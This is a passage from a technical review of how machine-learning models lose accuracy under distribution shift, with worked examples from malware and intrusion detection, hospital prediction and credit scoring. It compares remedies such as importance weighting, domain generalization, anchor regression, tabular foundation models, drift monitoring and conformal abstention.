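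The test was too small to show that language models stay accurate for longer. Each pair of years had only ten test apps, so one wrong answer changed the accuracy by ten percentage points. When Sabbah and colleagues repeated the Exaone test with 50 examples and 20 test apps, Exaone's scores stayed high overall but still dropped in certain years. Its best results also came only from the emulator data, which may contain an artefact that makes the task easy.

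A language model that reads an app's code may stay accurate for longer. Sabbah and colleagues describe LAMD, a system by Qian and others that picks out the security-relevant code and uses a language model to interpret it. LAMD's F1 score stayed around 0.9 over three successively later test sets, while Drebin's fell from 0.81 to 0.62. However, a language model may have learned about the test malware from security reports in its training data, which would break the first rule of TESSERACT even if all the apps in the prompt were older than the test apps.

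### Windows malware over 64 weeks

EMBER2024 covers a shorter period in much finer detail. For each of the 64 weeks from September 2023 to December 2024, Joyce and colleagues collected 50,500 files, half of them malicious. Most are Windows programs, and the rest are Android apps, Linux programs and PDF documents. The first 52 weeks are for training and the last 12 for testing. The labels come from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products. A file counts as malicious if at least five unrelated products flag it and as benign if none do. The dataset excludes files in between, which probably makes the main test easier than real use.

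Only 2,709 of the malicious test files, less than 1%, came from clearly new families, meaning those with at least ten files in the test set and none in the training set. Joyce and colleagues removed near-duplicates only within each week, so a test file may closely resemble one from an earlier week. This is realistic, because attackers often reuse a program for weeks, but the overall score therefore mostly measures detection of familiar malware.

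Joyce and colleagues used the new families for a separate test of how hard emerging malware is to detect. They also assembled a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal had flagged at first. The set includes files from all 64 weeks, and a detector would face such files even on the day its training data were collected, so it tests a detector against evasion more than against drift.

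A change in the data does not always accompany a loss of accuracy. Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026), in *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, trained decision trees on successive periods of EMBER2024 for six malware families and measured how much the trees' rules changed, using several measures and several ways of dividing the data. Larger changes accompanied larger losses for every pair of families in only one combination, which compared feature importance in fixed two-month periods.

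### Detectors on other datasets

A detector can also fail on data that someone else collected, even if they are no newer than its training data. Vieira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection*, trained tree-based detectors on two sets of Windows programs, EMBER-2018 and BODMAS, whose newest files date from September 2020. They tested the detectors on four other datasets that describe programs by the same 2,381 features. The table gives the results for the boosted-tree model that did best on held-out data. The last two columns give the share of malware it detected at false positive rates of 1% and 0.1%.

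| Test data | Files from | AUC | Detected at 1% | Detected at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER and BODMAS, held out | up to 2020 | 0.998 | 97.5% | 91.3% |
| TRITIUM, malware found in real use | 2022 | 0.998 | 96.3% | 81.1% |
| INFERNO, tools built by security testers | not stated | 0.977 | 86.5% | 81.9% |
| SOREL-20M, a large industry collection | 2017–2019 | 0.949 | 35.5% | 14.8% |
| ERMDS, deliberately disguised programs | 2022 | 0.550 | 9.4% | 3.0% |

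The age of the files does not explain these results. TRITIUM and ERMDS both date from 2022, about two years after the newest training files, yet the model detected 96% of the malware in TRITIUM and 9% in ERMDS. ERMDS consists of programs that its creators disguised, for instance by packing, which compresses or encrypts a program to make its contents hard to read. SOREL-20M is older than part of the training data, but the model still missed almost two-thirds of its malware at a false positive rate of 1%.

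The F1 score of 0.84 on ERMDS is misleading, because the AUC was 0.55, barely above chance. If about 72% of the files were malicious, a detector that flagged every file would have had the same F1. Vieira and colleagues list 30,229 malicious and 76,662 benign files, but those two scores cannot occur together with that mix, so the counts are probably swapped.

Adding ERMDS to the training data made the same kind of model much worse on SOREL-20M. It detected only 6% of the malware there at a 1% false positive rate, down from 35%, and its AUC fell from 0.949 to 0.654. Its results on TRITIUM and INFERNO at the same false positive rate barely changed. Chest X-ray models, by contrast, seemed to benefit from training on data from several hospitals. Vieira and colleagues attribute the drop on SOREL-20M to a mismatch between ERMDS and the other data. They tested no deep networks, so it is unclear whether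 those would transfer better.

Some malware benchmarks are so easy that a high score is little evidence that a detector is good. Bettaieb, D'hooge and colleagues (2025), in *Simplicity Performs, But Should It?*, found that simple models, including One-Rule, which bases every prediction on a single feature, did about as well as deep learning on several malware datasets. Tegegn and Rubin (2026), in *The Illusion of Success*, built an Android classifier that uses only an app's package name, the identifier its developer chose. It did about as well as leading detectors and sometimes better. A malware author can choose any unused name, so this classifier would be easy to evade. Its success suggests that the test apps contain clues to how they were made or collected. The leading detectors may also be using these clues.

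### Laboratory traffic and intrusion detectors

An intrusion detector looks for attacks in network traffic, usually in records of individual connections. Companies rarely publish their traffic, and nobody can label every connection in it reliably. Many researchers therefore use traffic from a laboratory, where they launch the attacks themselves, so they know which connections are malicious.

This arrangement can create shortcuts. Suppose a laboratory runs all its attacks from one Linux computer while simulated employees use Windows. Every packet carries a counter that typically starts at 64 on Linux and 128 on Windows and falls by one at each router. A detector could identify every attack in the laboratory by checking for a counter below 65. In a company where 30% of harmless traffic comes from phones and Linux servers, the same rule would raise false alarms on that 30% and miss every attack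 from a Windows computer. Testing on a random split of the laboratory traffic would not reveal the problem, as with the hospital stamp in the earlier example. The time of day can become a similar shortcut if the researchers ran all their attacks on one afternoon.

Attack tools also produce repetitive traffic. A program that guesses passwords may open thousands of connections with the same length and number of packets, and a random split will put identical records in both the training and test sets. A detector can then do well by memorizing them. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion*, found this problem while studying when to replace an intrusion detector with a retrained one. They used three standard benchmarks, CICIDS2017, UNSW-NB15 and ToN-IoT, and assigned each row of data to only one role. An audit still found identical records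 in different roles, because different rows can contain the same values. When they repeated the main experiments with each distinct record confined to one role, some of their earlier conclusions weakened.

Fernández-Barrios and colleagues also cite work by Jacobs and others showing that accurate network security models can rely on shortcuts that fail when conditions change. These findings give good reason to expect a detector to lose accuracy when it moves to another network, but they do not measure how much.

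Michel and colleagues compared how well different features hold up over time on UGR16, a dataset of network traffic. Ordinary connection records describe properties such as duration and size, which vary with the services people use. They added features that describe who connects to whom. An attacker who scans a network for weak points has to contact many machines, whatever tool they use, so the pattern of connections should change less than the details of each one. By the last test period, models with ordinary features had retained less of their performance, scoring 0.38 on the paper's own measure of retention, compared with 0.60 for models with features chosen for their stability. The measure is new, so these scores can't be compared with F1 scores or AUCs from other work.

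### False alarms at network scale

Suppose a company's network carries 10 million connections a day, of which 100 belong to attacks. An intrusion detector catches 95% of the attacks and flags 0.1% of harmless connections.

| | Connections per day | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless | 9,999,900 | about 10,000 |

Fewer than 1 in 100 alarms are real. If an analyst needs five minutes to check each one, the company needs about 105 people working eight-hour shifts every day. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless connections. Pendlebury and colleagues call this problem the base-rate fallacy. It is also why five in six alarms were false when a medical test moved to general practice. Malware scanners have the same problem, because most files on a company's computers are harmless. Vieira and colleagues' detector caught 97.5%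 of malware at the 1% threshold, which would therefore be too loose for many uses. The stricter threshold reduced detection on most of the outside datasets even further.

A small change in harmless traffic can cause many more false alarms while barely changing common measures of accuracy. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues use balanced accuracy, which for the detector in the example is the average of 95% and 99.9%, or 97.45%. If employees start using a new video service and the detector flags 0.2% of harmless connections instead of 0.1%, its balanced accuracy falls only to 97.40%, but the analysts get another 10,000 false alarms a day.

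## Which training methods make a model less sensitive to shift?

A model can do better on new data either because it is more accurate everywhere or because it loses less accuracy when the data change, and published results often do not separate the two. Suppose a hospital's model has an AUC of 0.85 on its own patients and 0.78 at another hospital. A replacement with AUCs of 0.90 and 0.83 is better at both hospitals but still loses 0.07. A replacement with AUCs of 0.80 and 0.78 loses only 0.02, but it is worse at the first hospital and no better at the second.

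### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift, the source data contain the right relation between inputs and outcomes but the wrong mix of inputs. Importance weighting corrects the mix by giving each source record the weight

$$w(x)=\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}$$

where $p_S(x)$ and $p_T(x)$ are the probabilities (or densities) of the input x in the source and the target. The developer then minimizes the weighted average loss. If P(Y|X) is the same in both places, the expected weighted loss on the source equals the expected ordinary loss on the target.

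Suppose older people make up 10% of patients in the source and 40% in the target, and a model is wrong for 30% of older patients and 10% of younger ones. Its expected error is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 10% = 12% in the source and 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 10% = 18% in the target. Importance weighting divides each group's share of the target by its share of the source, so each older patient gets a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4 and each younger one a weight of 0.6/0.9 ≈ 0.67.

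Applying these weights to the test errors gives the correct estimate of the target error, 18%, without any outcomes from the target. To lower that error, the developer has to retrain the model with the weights, so that older patients count for 40% of the training data instead of 10%. The new model might err on 20% of older patients and 14% of younger ones. Its error would then be 16.4% in the target and 14.6% in the source, an improvement in the target but a worse result in the source. This trade-off arises when a model is too simple to fit both groups well. A deep network that already fits every training record has almost no loss left to reweight, so the weights may hardly change it.

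Weighting also makes the data less informative, because a few records count for a lot. The effective sample size measures this:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{1{,}000^2}{100\times 4^2+900\times 0.67^2}\approx 500$$

The 1,000 weighted records give about as precise an estimate as 500 unweighted ones. If only 1% of the source patients were older, each older patient would have a weight of 40, and the effective sample size would be 61. If no source patients were older, the weight would be undefined. The lender in the earlier example has this last problem, because the loan officer never accepted anyone with both a missed payment and no steady job.

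When a model has many inputs, the source and target densities are unknown, so developers usually estimate their ratio by training a classifier to tell source records from target records and converting its predicted odds into weights. The weights become more extreme as the two groups become easier to separate, so the method works worst when the shift is large.

Weighting also fails if the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. In Butler and colleagues' hypothetical sepsis case, the hospitals used different monitors, and no weighting of patients could correct for that.

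### Learning from several domains

Unlike importance weighting, domain generalization does not require inputs from the target domain. The developer trains the model on several source domains, such as different hospitals, hoping that patterns that are stable across them will also hold in a new one.

Invariant learning puts this idea into the training objective. Suppose dermatologists at two hospitals sometimes draw a mark beside a suspicious mole before photographing it. At both hospitals, 70% of moles with an irregular border are malignant. Of the marked moles, 80% are malignant at one hospital and 50% at the other. A model trained in the ordinary way on the pooled photographs would use both the mark and the border. Invariant risk minimization, the best-known method of this kind, adds a penalty when the best way to turn the model's features into a prediction differs between domains. The penalty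 discourages use of the mark but not of the border. If both hospitals marked moles in the same way, the penalty would not discourage use of the mark either, so the training domains have to differ in the respect that will change later.

Another method is to train the network until a classifier can no longer identify a record's domain from the network's internal features. This reduces the divergence in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, but it can raise λ, the smallest combined error any model in the class can achieve across the two domains. Suppose 40% of patients at one hospital are sick and 5% at another. If the features have the same distribution at both hospitals, the model flags the same share of patients, q, as sick at each. Its error rate is at least |0.40 − q| at the first and |q − 0.05| at the second, so the two error rates add up to at least 35 percentage points.

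Worst-group training minimizes the loss of whichever group the model serves worst:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Suppose 900 training records come from a large hospital and 100 from a small one. Model A is wrong for 5% of patients at the large hospital and 25% at the small one, or 7% on average. Model B is wrong for 10% and 12%, or 10.2% on average. Ordinary training would produce model A, and worst-group training would produce model B. At a new hospital whose patients are any mixture of these two groups, model B's error cannot exceed 12%, while model A's could reach 25%. This guarantee does not apply to a hospital with an unfamiliar scanner, because its patients are not a mixture of the two groups.

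Distributionally robust optimization, of which worst-group training is one version, can also protect against every distribution within some distance r of the source. (Adversarial training applies a similar worst-case idea to each input separately.) In their theoretical paper on robust learning, Li and colleagues bound the excess loss of this method on the target:

$$\text{excess loss on the target}\;\le\; L\cdot d_r + C_2(r) + C_n$$

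Here $d_r$ is the distance from the target to the nearest distribution that the radius covers, and L and $C_n$ have the same meanings as in their bound for ordinary training. A larger radius reduces $d_r$ but raises $C_2(r)$, the penalty for excessive caution. To choose r well, the developer has to know roughly how large the shift will be. A developer who knows the direction of the shift but may badly underestimate its size can do better with robust satisficing, which limits how fast the loss grows with distance instead of fixing a radius. Li and colleagues tested both methods on inventory problems, so their results are weak evidence of how much either would help a hospital or a bank.

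### Comparisons with ordinary training

By 2020, researchers had proposed many domain generalization methods and tested them under inconsistent conditions. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test, DomainBed, with seven image datasets and nine algorithms. Ordinary training, done carefully, matched or beat the best published results on all seven datasets.

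Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argued that a domain generalization method is incomplete unless it includes a way to choose its settings. Most of these methods have a setting for the strength of the penalty, and the best value depends on the target, for which the developer has no outcome data. A researcher who tunes the penalty on the target's test data therefore uses information that a hospital installing the model would not have.

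*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) offers one explanation for the disappointing results. The error on an unseen domain equals the error on the training domains plus the gap between the two errors. A penalty meant to shrink this gap may raise the training error by as much or more, because the optimizer has to trade one against the other. The paper proposes minimizing the penalty only among models that already fit the training data as well as possible.

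*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) similarly compared 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks using tabular data, the usual form of lending and hospital records. The table shows how much accuracy tuned boosted trees lost on six of these tasks, and whether each task's training data came from several domains, as domain generalization methods require.

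| Prediction | Training and test data differ in | Change in accuracy, percentage points | Several training domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment of a home-equity credit line | outside estimate of the borrower's risk | −22.6 | no |
| Death in hospital after intensive care | type of insurance | −6.3 | yes |
| Sepsis within six hours | length of stay | −6.1 | no |
| Readmission of diabetic patients | source of admission | −5.9 | yes |
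| Diabetes | race | −4.5 | yes |
| Hypertension | body mass index | −4.4 | no |

Gardner and colleagues chose only tasks where strong ordinary models had a statistically significant gap between their accuracy on the source and under shift, so these losses are not typical of tabular data. No robust method consistently beat the ordinary ones. Some reduced the gap but were also less accurate on the source, like the model with AUCs of 0.80 and 0.78 in the opening example. The benchmark's only loan task had no separate training domains, so it doesn't show whether domain generalization would help a lender.

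Across all tasks and methods, accuracy on the source and the change in outcome frequencies together explained 99% of the variation in accuracy on the target. Part of this is arithmetic, as in the Home Credit results, because accuracy can change with the default rate even if the model's predictions do not. Much of the variation probably also came from differences in difficulty between tasks. Still, the result suggests that a developer without target data should usually start with the model most accurate on the source. This is consistent with D'Amour and colleagues' finding that source scores were a poor guide to choosing between models, because the models they compared had nearly identical source scores.

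*Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) summarizes three other tests, which also found no special method that consistently did better than ordinary training. WhyShift compared 22 methods on five tabular datasets, Wild-Tab compared ten generalization methods with ordinary training on three tabular datasets, and Wild-Time tested 13 methods on data that change over time.

A special method can also do better than ordinary training with one network and worse with another. In the experiment with noisy digits described earlier, Li and colleagues tested over 20 domain generalization methods and gave detailed results for eight. With the small network, all eight had a higher average accuracy than ordinary training at the fifth noise level, although the advantage of worst-group training was small enough to be due to chance. With the large network, only spectral decoupling did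 better, scoring 92% compared with 84% for ordinary training. Another of the eight, which penalizes differences in loss between domains, scored 74% with the small network and 32% with the large one.

### Intensive care records from nine databases

*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) has more encouraging results. It used the hospital records of 400,000 patients from nine databases in the United States, Europe and China to predict circulatory failure eight hours ahead, acute kidney injury 48 hours ahead, and two related blood values.

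Their method rests on a distinction between causes and habits. Drugs called vasopressors raise blood pressure at every hospital. Patients who receive them are also more likely to die, because doctors give them to the very ill, but how much more likely depends on each hospital's treatment policy. Anchor regression discourages a model from relying on relations of this second sort by penalizing predictions that are too high on average at one hospital and too low at another. It minimizes

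$$\sum_{e}\Big[\sum_{i\in e} r_i^2+(\gamma-1)\,n_e\,\bar r_e^{\,2}\Big]$$

where $r_i$ is the observed outcome minus the predicted one for patient i, and $\bar r_e$ is the average of these differences in environment e, which here is a database with $n_e$ records. With γ = 1, this is ordinary least squares. Suppose two environments have 100 patients each. Model A has a total squared error of 90, but its average differences are 0.3 and −0.3. Model B has a total squared error of 100, and its averages are both zero. Model A's penalty is (γ − 1) × 2 × 100 × 0.09 = 18(γ − 1), so ordinary regression would select model A, while any γ above about 1.56 would select model B. In theory, a larger γ protects against larger shifts, provided they resemble the differences between the training environments.

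Londschien and colleagues also built a version for boosted trees, called anchor boosting, but the theoretical guarantee for linear models does not cover it. They reserved three databases for testing because those differed most from the rest: one with sparser data from hospitals around Chicago, one from a Chinese children's hospital and one limited to patients with suspected infections. The penalty improved predictions on new databases, most clearly on the most dissimilar ones, so a general adult ward would probably gain less. They did not test deep networks. Earlier work on intensive care by Rockenschaub and others found that many domain generalization methods gave little benefit over simple baselines.

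The study also found that the best use of outside data depends on how many patient records a hospital has of its own. With few or none, it should use a model built on outside data unchanged. With more, it should refit that model to its own patients. Once it has enough, it should train on its own patients alone, because the outside data add nothing. In earlier work on these databases, which Londschien and colleagues cite, quadrupling the outside data improved performance about as much as doubling the local data, so each outside record helped less than a local one.

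### Choosing predictors by cause

If the training hospitals do not differ in the right way, a developer can still work out in advance which relations are likely to change. Butler and colleagues propose a four-stage framework for healthcare. First, the developer decides what to predict, from which inputs and in which settings. Second, the developer draws a causal graph that shows which variables affect which others and where each expected shift enters. Third, the developer checks whether enough stable inputs remain for a useful prediction and whether the model meets practical limits such as privacy and cost. The developer chooses a method in the fourth stage, after these checks.

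One example is a model that predicts whether a patient will have severe dementia in two years. Its possible inputs are a blood biomarker and whether the patient takes donepezil, a drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. Some clinics prescribe donepezil only when symptoms are advanced, and others at the first signs. Suppose 60% of patients on the drug develop severe dementia at a clinic that prescribes it late, and 15% at a clinic that prescribes it early. A model trained at the first clinic would greatly overstate the risk for patients on the drug at the second. A causal graph would show an arrow from the clinic's policy to the prescription but none to the biomarker, which suggests leaving the drug out of the model or adjusting for the policy.

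In a skin cancer example, the graph shows that doctors' marks on the skin depend on local habits. The developer can remove the marks from the training images or, with data from enough sites, train the model to ignore them. The form of a shift can also suggest a remedy. In brain wave recordings, the reference voltage drifts and adds roughly the same amount to all nearby channels, so subtracting their average removes much of the drift.

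The framework requires the developer to know how staff order tests and prescribe drugs, which of these practices vary, and which variables influence both inputs and outcomes. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that real causal graphs are often incomplete or wrong, and that an unstable input may still be useful if the shift is weak. They reason through dementia and skin cancer cases but do not measure how much accuracy the framework would preserve.

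A test on real patients shows that dropping unstable information can make a model perform worse. Many developers leave out which blood tests staff order, and when, because these choices vary between hospitals. Jeanselme and colleagues included this information in DeepJoint, a recurrent network that predicts survival after the first 24 hours of intensive care. At the same time, the network learns to predict when staff will order the next tests and which of 21 tests they have done. When trained on patients admitted on weekdays and tested on weekend patients, it did better than models that ignored this information. One explanation is that staff order more tests for patients who worry them. However, the weekend patients came from the same hospital, and another hospital's routines may differ much more.

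Results were better in network security. Michel and colleagues chose features for their stability, and the models that used them retained more of their performance in later periods.

### Training and validating in time order

A developer who expects gradual drift can reduce the shift by training on more recent records. Suppose a company has data from January to December and will use its model from the following January. With the usual time-based split, it would train on January to September and validate on October to December, leaving a three-month gap between the last training record and the model's first use. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* recommends the reverse order, which here would mean validating on January to March and training on April to December. Training then includes the newest records, and validation still measures performance on data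 from outside the training period.

The paper tested the parts of this argument separately on the TabReD datasets. Moving the training data next to the test period, with the validation and test sets held fixed, improved three kinds of neural network by 1.6% on average. Choosing validation data so that its time gap from the training data was closer to the test data's gap improved them by 0.6%. The complete method improved 11 kinds of model by 2.2% on average, and boosted trees gained about as much as most neural networks. Random division did about as well on average, but it increased the standard deviation of the scores by an average of 154%, compared with 17% for the complete method.

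Validating on data from before the training period works only if the data change about as much going back a quarter as going forward one. In a recession, the quarter before the training period may be very different from the quarter after it. The developer still needs a final out-of-time test on later records, because older data can't be used to measure how the model performs under new conditions. Lenders probably gain less from the method than most companies, because they learn the outcomes of their loans so late.

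Time can also be an input, but adding the year, month, day and hour as ordinary features made the networks slightly worse. The paper instead represents time as a set of sine and cosine waves with yearly, monthly, weekly and daily periods, plus an optional trend. This improved a plain network by 1.3%, but the average gain across three types of network was only 0.5%. The waves can represent the weekly rhythm of food deliveries but cannot predict an event that does not recur on a schedule, such as a pandemic.

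### Foundation models

A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained once on a very large number of tables for use on many others. One such model, TabPFN, learned from millions of synthetic tables. A user gives it a labeled table and new rows, and it predicts the outcomes of the new rows without updating its parameters.

Helli and colleagues adapted TabPFN to drift by generating its synthetic training tables from random causal models in which the strength of some relations changes over time. The network could therefore learn to recognize how a relation is changing and extrapolate the change. They compared the resulting Drift-Resilient TabPFN with other models on eight synthetic and ten real datasets, using later periods for testing.

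The network trained on drifting tables had an AUC of 0.844 on the later periods of the synthetic datasets, compared with 0.749 for the best rival. On the real datasets, the AUCs were 0.822 and 0.820, a difference well within the margin of error. Helli and colleagues suggest that the network's lead was larger on the synthetic data because the shifts there were stronger, while real shifts are more complex and harder to extrapolate. Another likely reason is that the synthetic test data resembled the network's training tables.

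On the real datasets, Drift-Resilient TabPFN was more accurate than CatBoost, a widely used version of boosted trees, but its accuracy fell by about as much after the training period. The foundation model's AUC went from 0.887 within the training period to 0.822 afterwards, and CatBoost's went from about 0.86 to just under 0.80. Drift-Resilient TabPFN had a clearer advantage in calibration on the later data. The average difference between its predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies was 0.062, compared with 0.083 for the next best model and about 0.16 for CatBoost. Drift-Resilient TabPFN's design limits it to fairly small datasets.

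Newer foundation models do well in credit scoring. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 loan datasets. TabPFN-3 had the highest average AUC, 0.764, and the best conventional method, CatBoost, had 0.750. The lead was larger when data were scarce. With 750 loans, TabPFN-3 scored 0.700 and CatBoost 0.677, while with 30,000 they scored 0.763 and 0.754. When the researchers removed defaults until only 0.25% of borrowers defaulted, TabPFN-3 scored 0.718 and CatBoost 0.683.

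These results are relevant to lenders with few loans. However, they come from cross-validation, so they show that accuracy is higher, but not that it falls less in a recession or with new kinds of borrower.

TabPFN-3 also underpredicted the average default rate in all 14 datasets, by 1.4 percentage points on average, while logistic regression was almost exactly right. This may matter little to a lender that only ranks applicants. For a bank that uses the predictions to decide how much to set aside for losses, the error would add to any underprediction that a recession causes. Recalibration can correct a known bias, but only for conditions like those in the data used to recalibrate. Baesens and colleagues list economic change among the conditions in which knowledge from pre-training could mislead a model.

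Medical imaging foundation models could offer a similar advantage, because pre-training on large collections of scans exposes a network to more machines and patients than any one hospital could supply. Experiments with CLIP, a general model trained on a huge number of captioned images, suggest that this advantage depends on what the collection contains. Li and colleagues cite earlier research that attributes CLIP's robustness on variants of ordinary photographs mainly to the diversity of its training data. But when they adapted CLIP to new tasks and introduced a kind of shift that was rare in its pre-training data, even a mild shift reduced its performance more than that of networks trained from scratch. Further training on that kind of shift made CLIP considerably more robust.

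By analogy, a medical model trained on data from many hospitals could still fail on images from an unfamiliar scanner. Those experiments did not use medical scans, so they can't show how likely this is. A developer would have to compare the foundation model with an ordinary network at both the original and the new hospital, because a high score at the new one could come from better accuracy everywhere rather than less sensitivity to the shift.

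### Which methods have the best evidence?

The best-supported method is to make the training data more like the data the model will be used on, by including the newest records and, where possible, records from several sites. The gains from newer records are small, but they appeared in many kinds of model on real data. The evidence for adding sites is good in medicine but does not hold everywhere. Adding disguised programs to a malware detector's training data made it much worse on another collection of programs.

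The next step is to choose the strongest ordinary model, which TableShift and the other benchmarks support as a starting point. Recent tabular foundation models are also candidates, especially for small datasets. The evidence supports higher accuracy, but on real data the drop in accuracy under shift has stayed about the same.

Anchor regression and anchor boosting rank third. They are the only domain generalization methods here with a clear benefit on large-scale, real hospital data, but that evidence comes from one study by the methods' developers. Two of its authors had also worked on the underlying data or theory.

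Causal selection of predictors has a convincing rationale, but few studies have measured its effect, and the weekend experiment shows that its simplest form, dropping unstable predictors, can backfire. Importance weighting is mathematically sound under pure covariate shift, but developers can rarely confirm that they face that kind of shift. General-purpose invariant and worst-group training rank last because they have not consistently outperformed ordinary training, even though researchers have tested them more thoroughly than any other method.

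## How can an operator notice shift after deployment, and what can be done then?

Tracking a model's accuracy requires true outcomes, which in practice come late or never, as with loan repayments, blocked transfers and most network connections. Operators therefore monitor the inputs and the model's scores, which they have immediately, and treat a change in them as a sign that accuracy may have fallen.

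### The population stability index

Credit analysts commonly measure such changes with the population stability index, or PSI. They divide borrowers into bands, usually by score, and compare each band's current share with its share when the bank developed the model:

$$\mathrm{PSI}=\sum_b (a_b-e_b)\,\ln\frac{a_b}{e_b}$$

Here $e_b$ is the expected share of band b and $a_b$ the actual share. The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no term is negative and a rise in one band cannot cancel a fall in another.

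| Risk band | Expected | Actual | Difference | ln(actual/expected) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |

The population stability index (PSI) is 0.063. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means the population is stable and one above 0.25 means it has changed a lot, so this change would not raise an alarm.

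Suppose the default rates in the three bands are 2%, 5% and 10%, and the model predicts those rates. If only the mix changes, as in the table, the overall default rate rises from 4.5% to 5.3%, but the model's prediction for each band is still correct. Now suppose the mix stays at 50/30/20 but a recession doubles the default rate in each band. The overall rate rises to 9%, twice what the model predicts, while the PSI is zero. This is pure concept shift, and no measure that uses only inputs or scores can detect it.

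### Why drift tests raise harmless alarms

A two-sample test measures the difference between two sets of records and calculates how likely a difference at least that large would be if both sets came from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, compares one variable by finding the largest gap between its two cumulative distributions. Other tests compare many variables at once.

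With 200 records in each set, the gap must be about 14 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, but with 100,000 in each, 0.6 points is enough. On a busy network, the test will therefore detect almost any change, however small. Testing many variables also causes false alarms, because 100 tests at the 5% level produce about five even if nothing has changed.

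Even a large change may be harmless. If a lender attracts many new customers with long, clean credit histories, the test will detect the change, but the model may predict repayment better for these customers than for the old ones.

Operators can respond to fewer alarms by waiting for several in a row. In their study of when to replace an intrusion detector, Fernández-Barrios and colleagues set the threshold so that about 5% of unchanged periods would exceed it, and acted only after three consecutive alarms. If the periods were independent, three given unchanged periods would all exceed it by chance about once in 8,000 times. The remaining alarms still showed only that the traffic had changed. More sensitive monitors did not lead to better replacement decisions in any setting the researchers tried.

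An operator can instead look for change in the features that the network computes. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (Zha, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes an intrusion detector that keeps the feature-extracting part of its network fixed, clusters recent traffic by those features, and looks for outliers. This should reduce alarms over details that the network ignores. But if the network also ignores whatever distinguishes a new attack, the attack will be grouped with harmless traffic and won't appear as an outlier.

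An operator can also estimate accuracy from the model's confidence, using a method called ATC. If a model is right on 90% of a labeled sample, the operator finds the confidence level that 90% of the sample exceeds. The share of new cases above that level is the estimate of current accuracy. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues tested ATC and a related method. ATC cannot detect the recession in the example, because the applications, and therefore the model's confidence, stay the same.

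Labeling a small random sample of cases can reveal a change that no input monitor would detect. If a model's error rate rises from 5% to 10%, an operator who labels 200 random cases should find about 20 errors instead of 10, a difference that chance would rarely produce. This works less well for rare events. On a network where one connection in 100,000 is an attack, 200 random connections will almost certainly include no attacks.

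Attackers who know how an operator monitors for change may also be able to manipulate the drift detector itself.

### Letting the model abstain

An operator can assess each case, rather than a whole population, to determine whether the model should decide it. Conformal evaluation does this by comparing the case with labeled examples that the model did not train on. Malware researchers introduced it in a system called Transcend in 2017 and revised it in Transcendent in 2022.

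Suppose a detector labels a new app benign. The operator computes a strangeness score for the app, such as its distance from typical benign apps, and the same score for n known benign apps. The app's credibility is

$$\text{credibility}=\frac{1+\text{number of known apps at least as strange}}{n+1}$$

If only 4 of 999 known benign apps are at least as strange as a new app labelled "benign", the label's credibility is 5/1,000, or 0.005, counting the new app itself. The label then deserves little trust, and the operator can send the app to an analyst. A rising share of such apps is also a sign of drift.

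In *DRMD*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) trained a network both to classify apps and to decide when to abstain, instead of adding a rejection rule to a finished classifier. They used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good decisions. The network either labels each app or sends it for manual labeling. They tested it on Android apps in time order and compared it with standard detectors. Its AUT, a detector's average score over the test period, was on average 8.66 points higher when it classified every app and 10.90 points higher when it could also reject apps. The two gains may have different baselines, so the difference between them does not necessarily measure the value of rejection.

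Rejection makes accuracy look better partly because it removes hard cases from the calculation. Suppose a detector misclassifies 100 of 1,000 apps, and a rejection rule sets aside 100 apps, including 60 of the misclassified ones. Accuracy on the remaining 900 is 95.6%, compared with 90% on all 1,000. The detector is no better, and an analyst now has the 100 rejected apps to examine. If drift gets worse, the rule may reject more apps than the analysts can handle.

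### When conformal guarantees lapse

Conformal methods can guarantee mathematically that a new case's credibility is 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time, provided the case comes from the same distribution as the labeled examples. This is because such a case is equally likely to take any place in the ranking by strangeness. After a shift, new cases as a group may be stranger than the old ones, and the guarantee no longer holds.

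Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tested what happens then, using medical summaries written by a large language model. A second language model scores how well the source document supports each sentence in the summary, and the system flags sentences with low scores for review. The aim was that no more than 15% of documents should contain an unsupported sentence that the system had failed to flag. For n labeled documents, of which a share $\hat R$ contain such a sentence, the method uses the threshold with the fewest flags that satisfies

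$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R+\frac{1}{n+1}\le 0.15$$

With 350 labeled documents, this allows at most 51 with a missed error.

When Bedi and colleagues split a set of hospital discharge summaries at random, 12.7% of the test documents had a missed error. When they set the threshold on short documents and tested it on long ones, 17.5% did, which was above the limit. Longer documents have more opportunities for error. If each sentence had a 1% chance of containing a missed error, a 10-sentence summary would have at least one about 10% of the time, and a 20-sentence summary about 18%.

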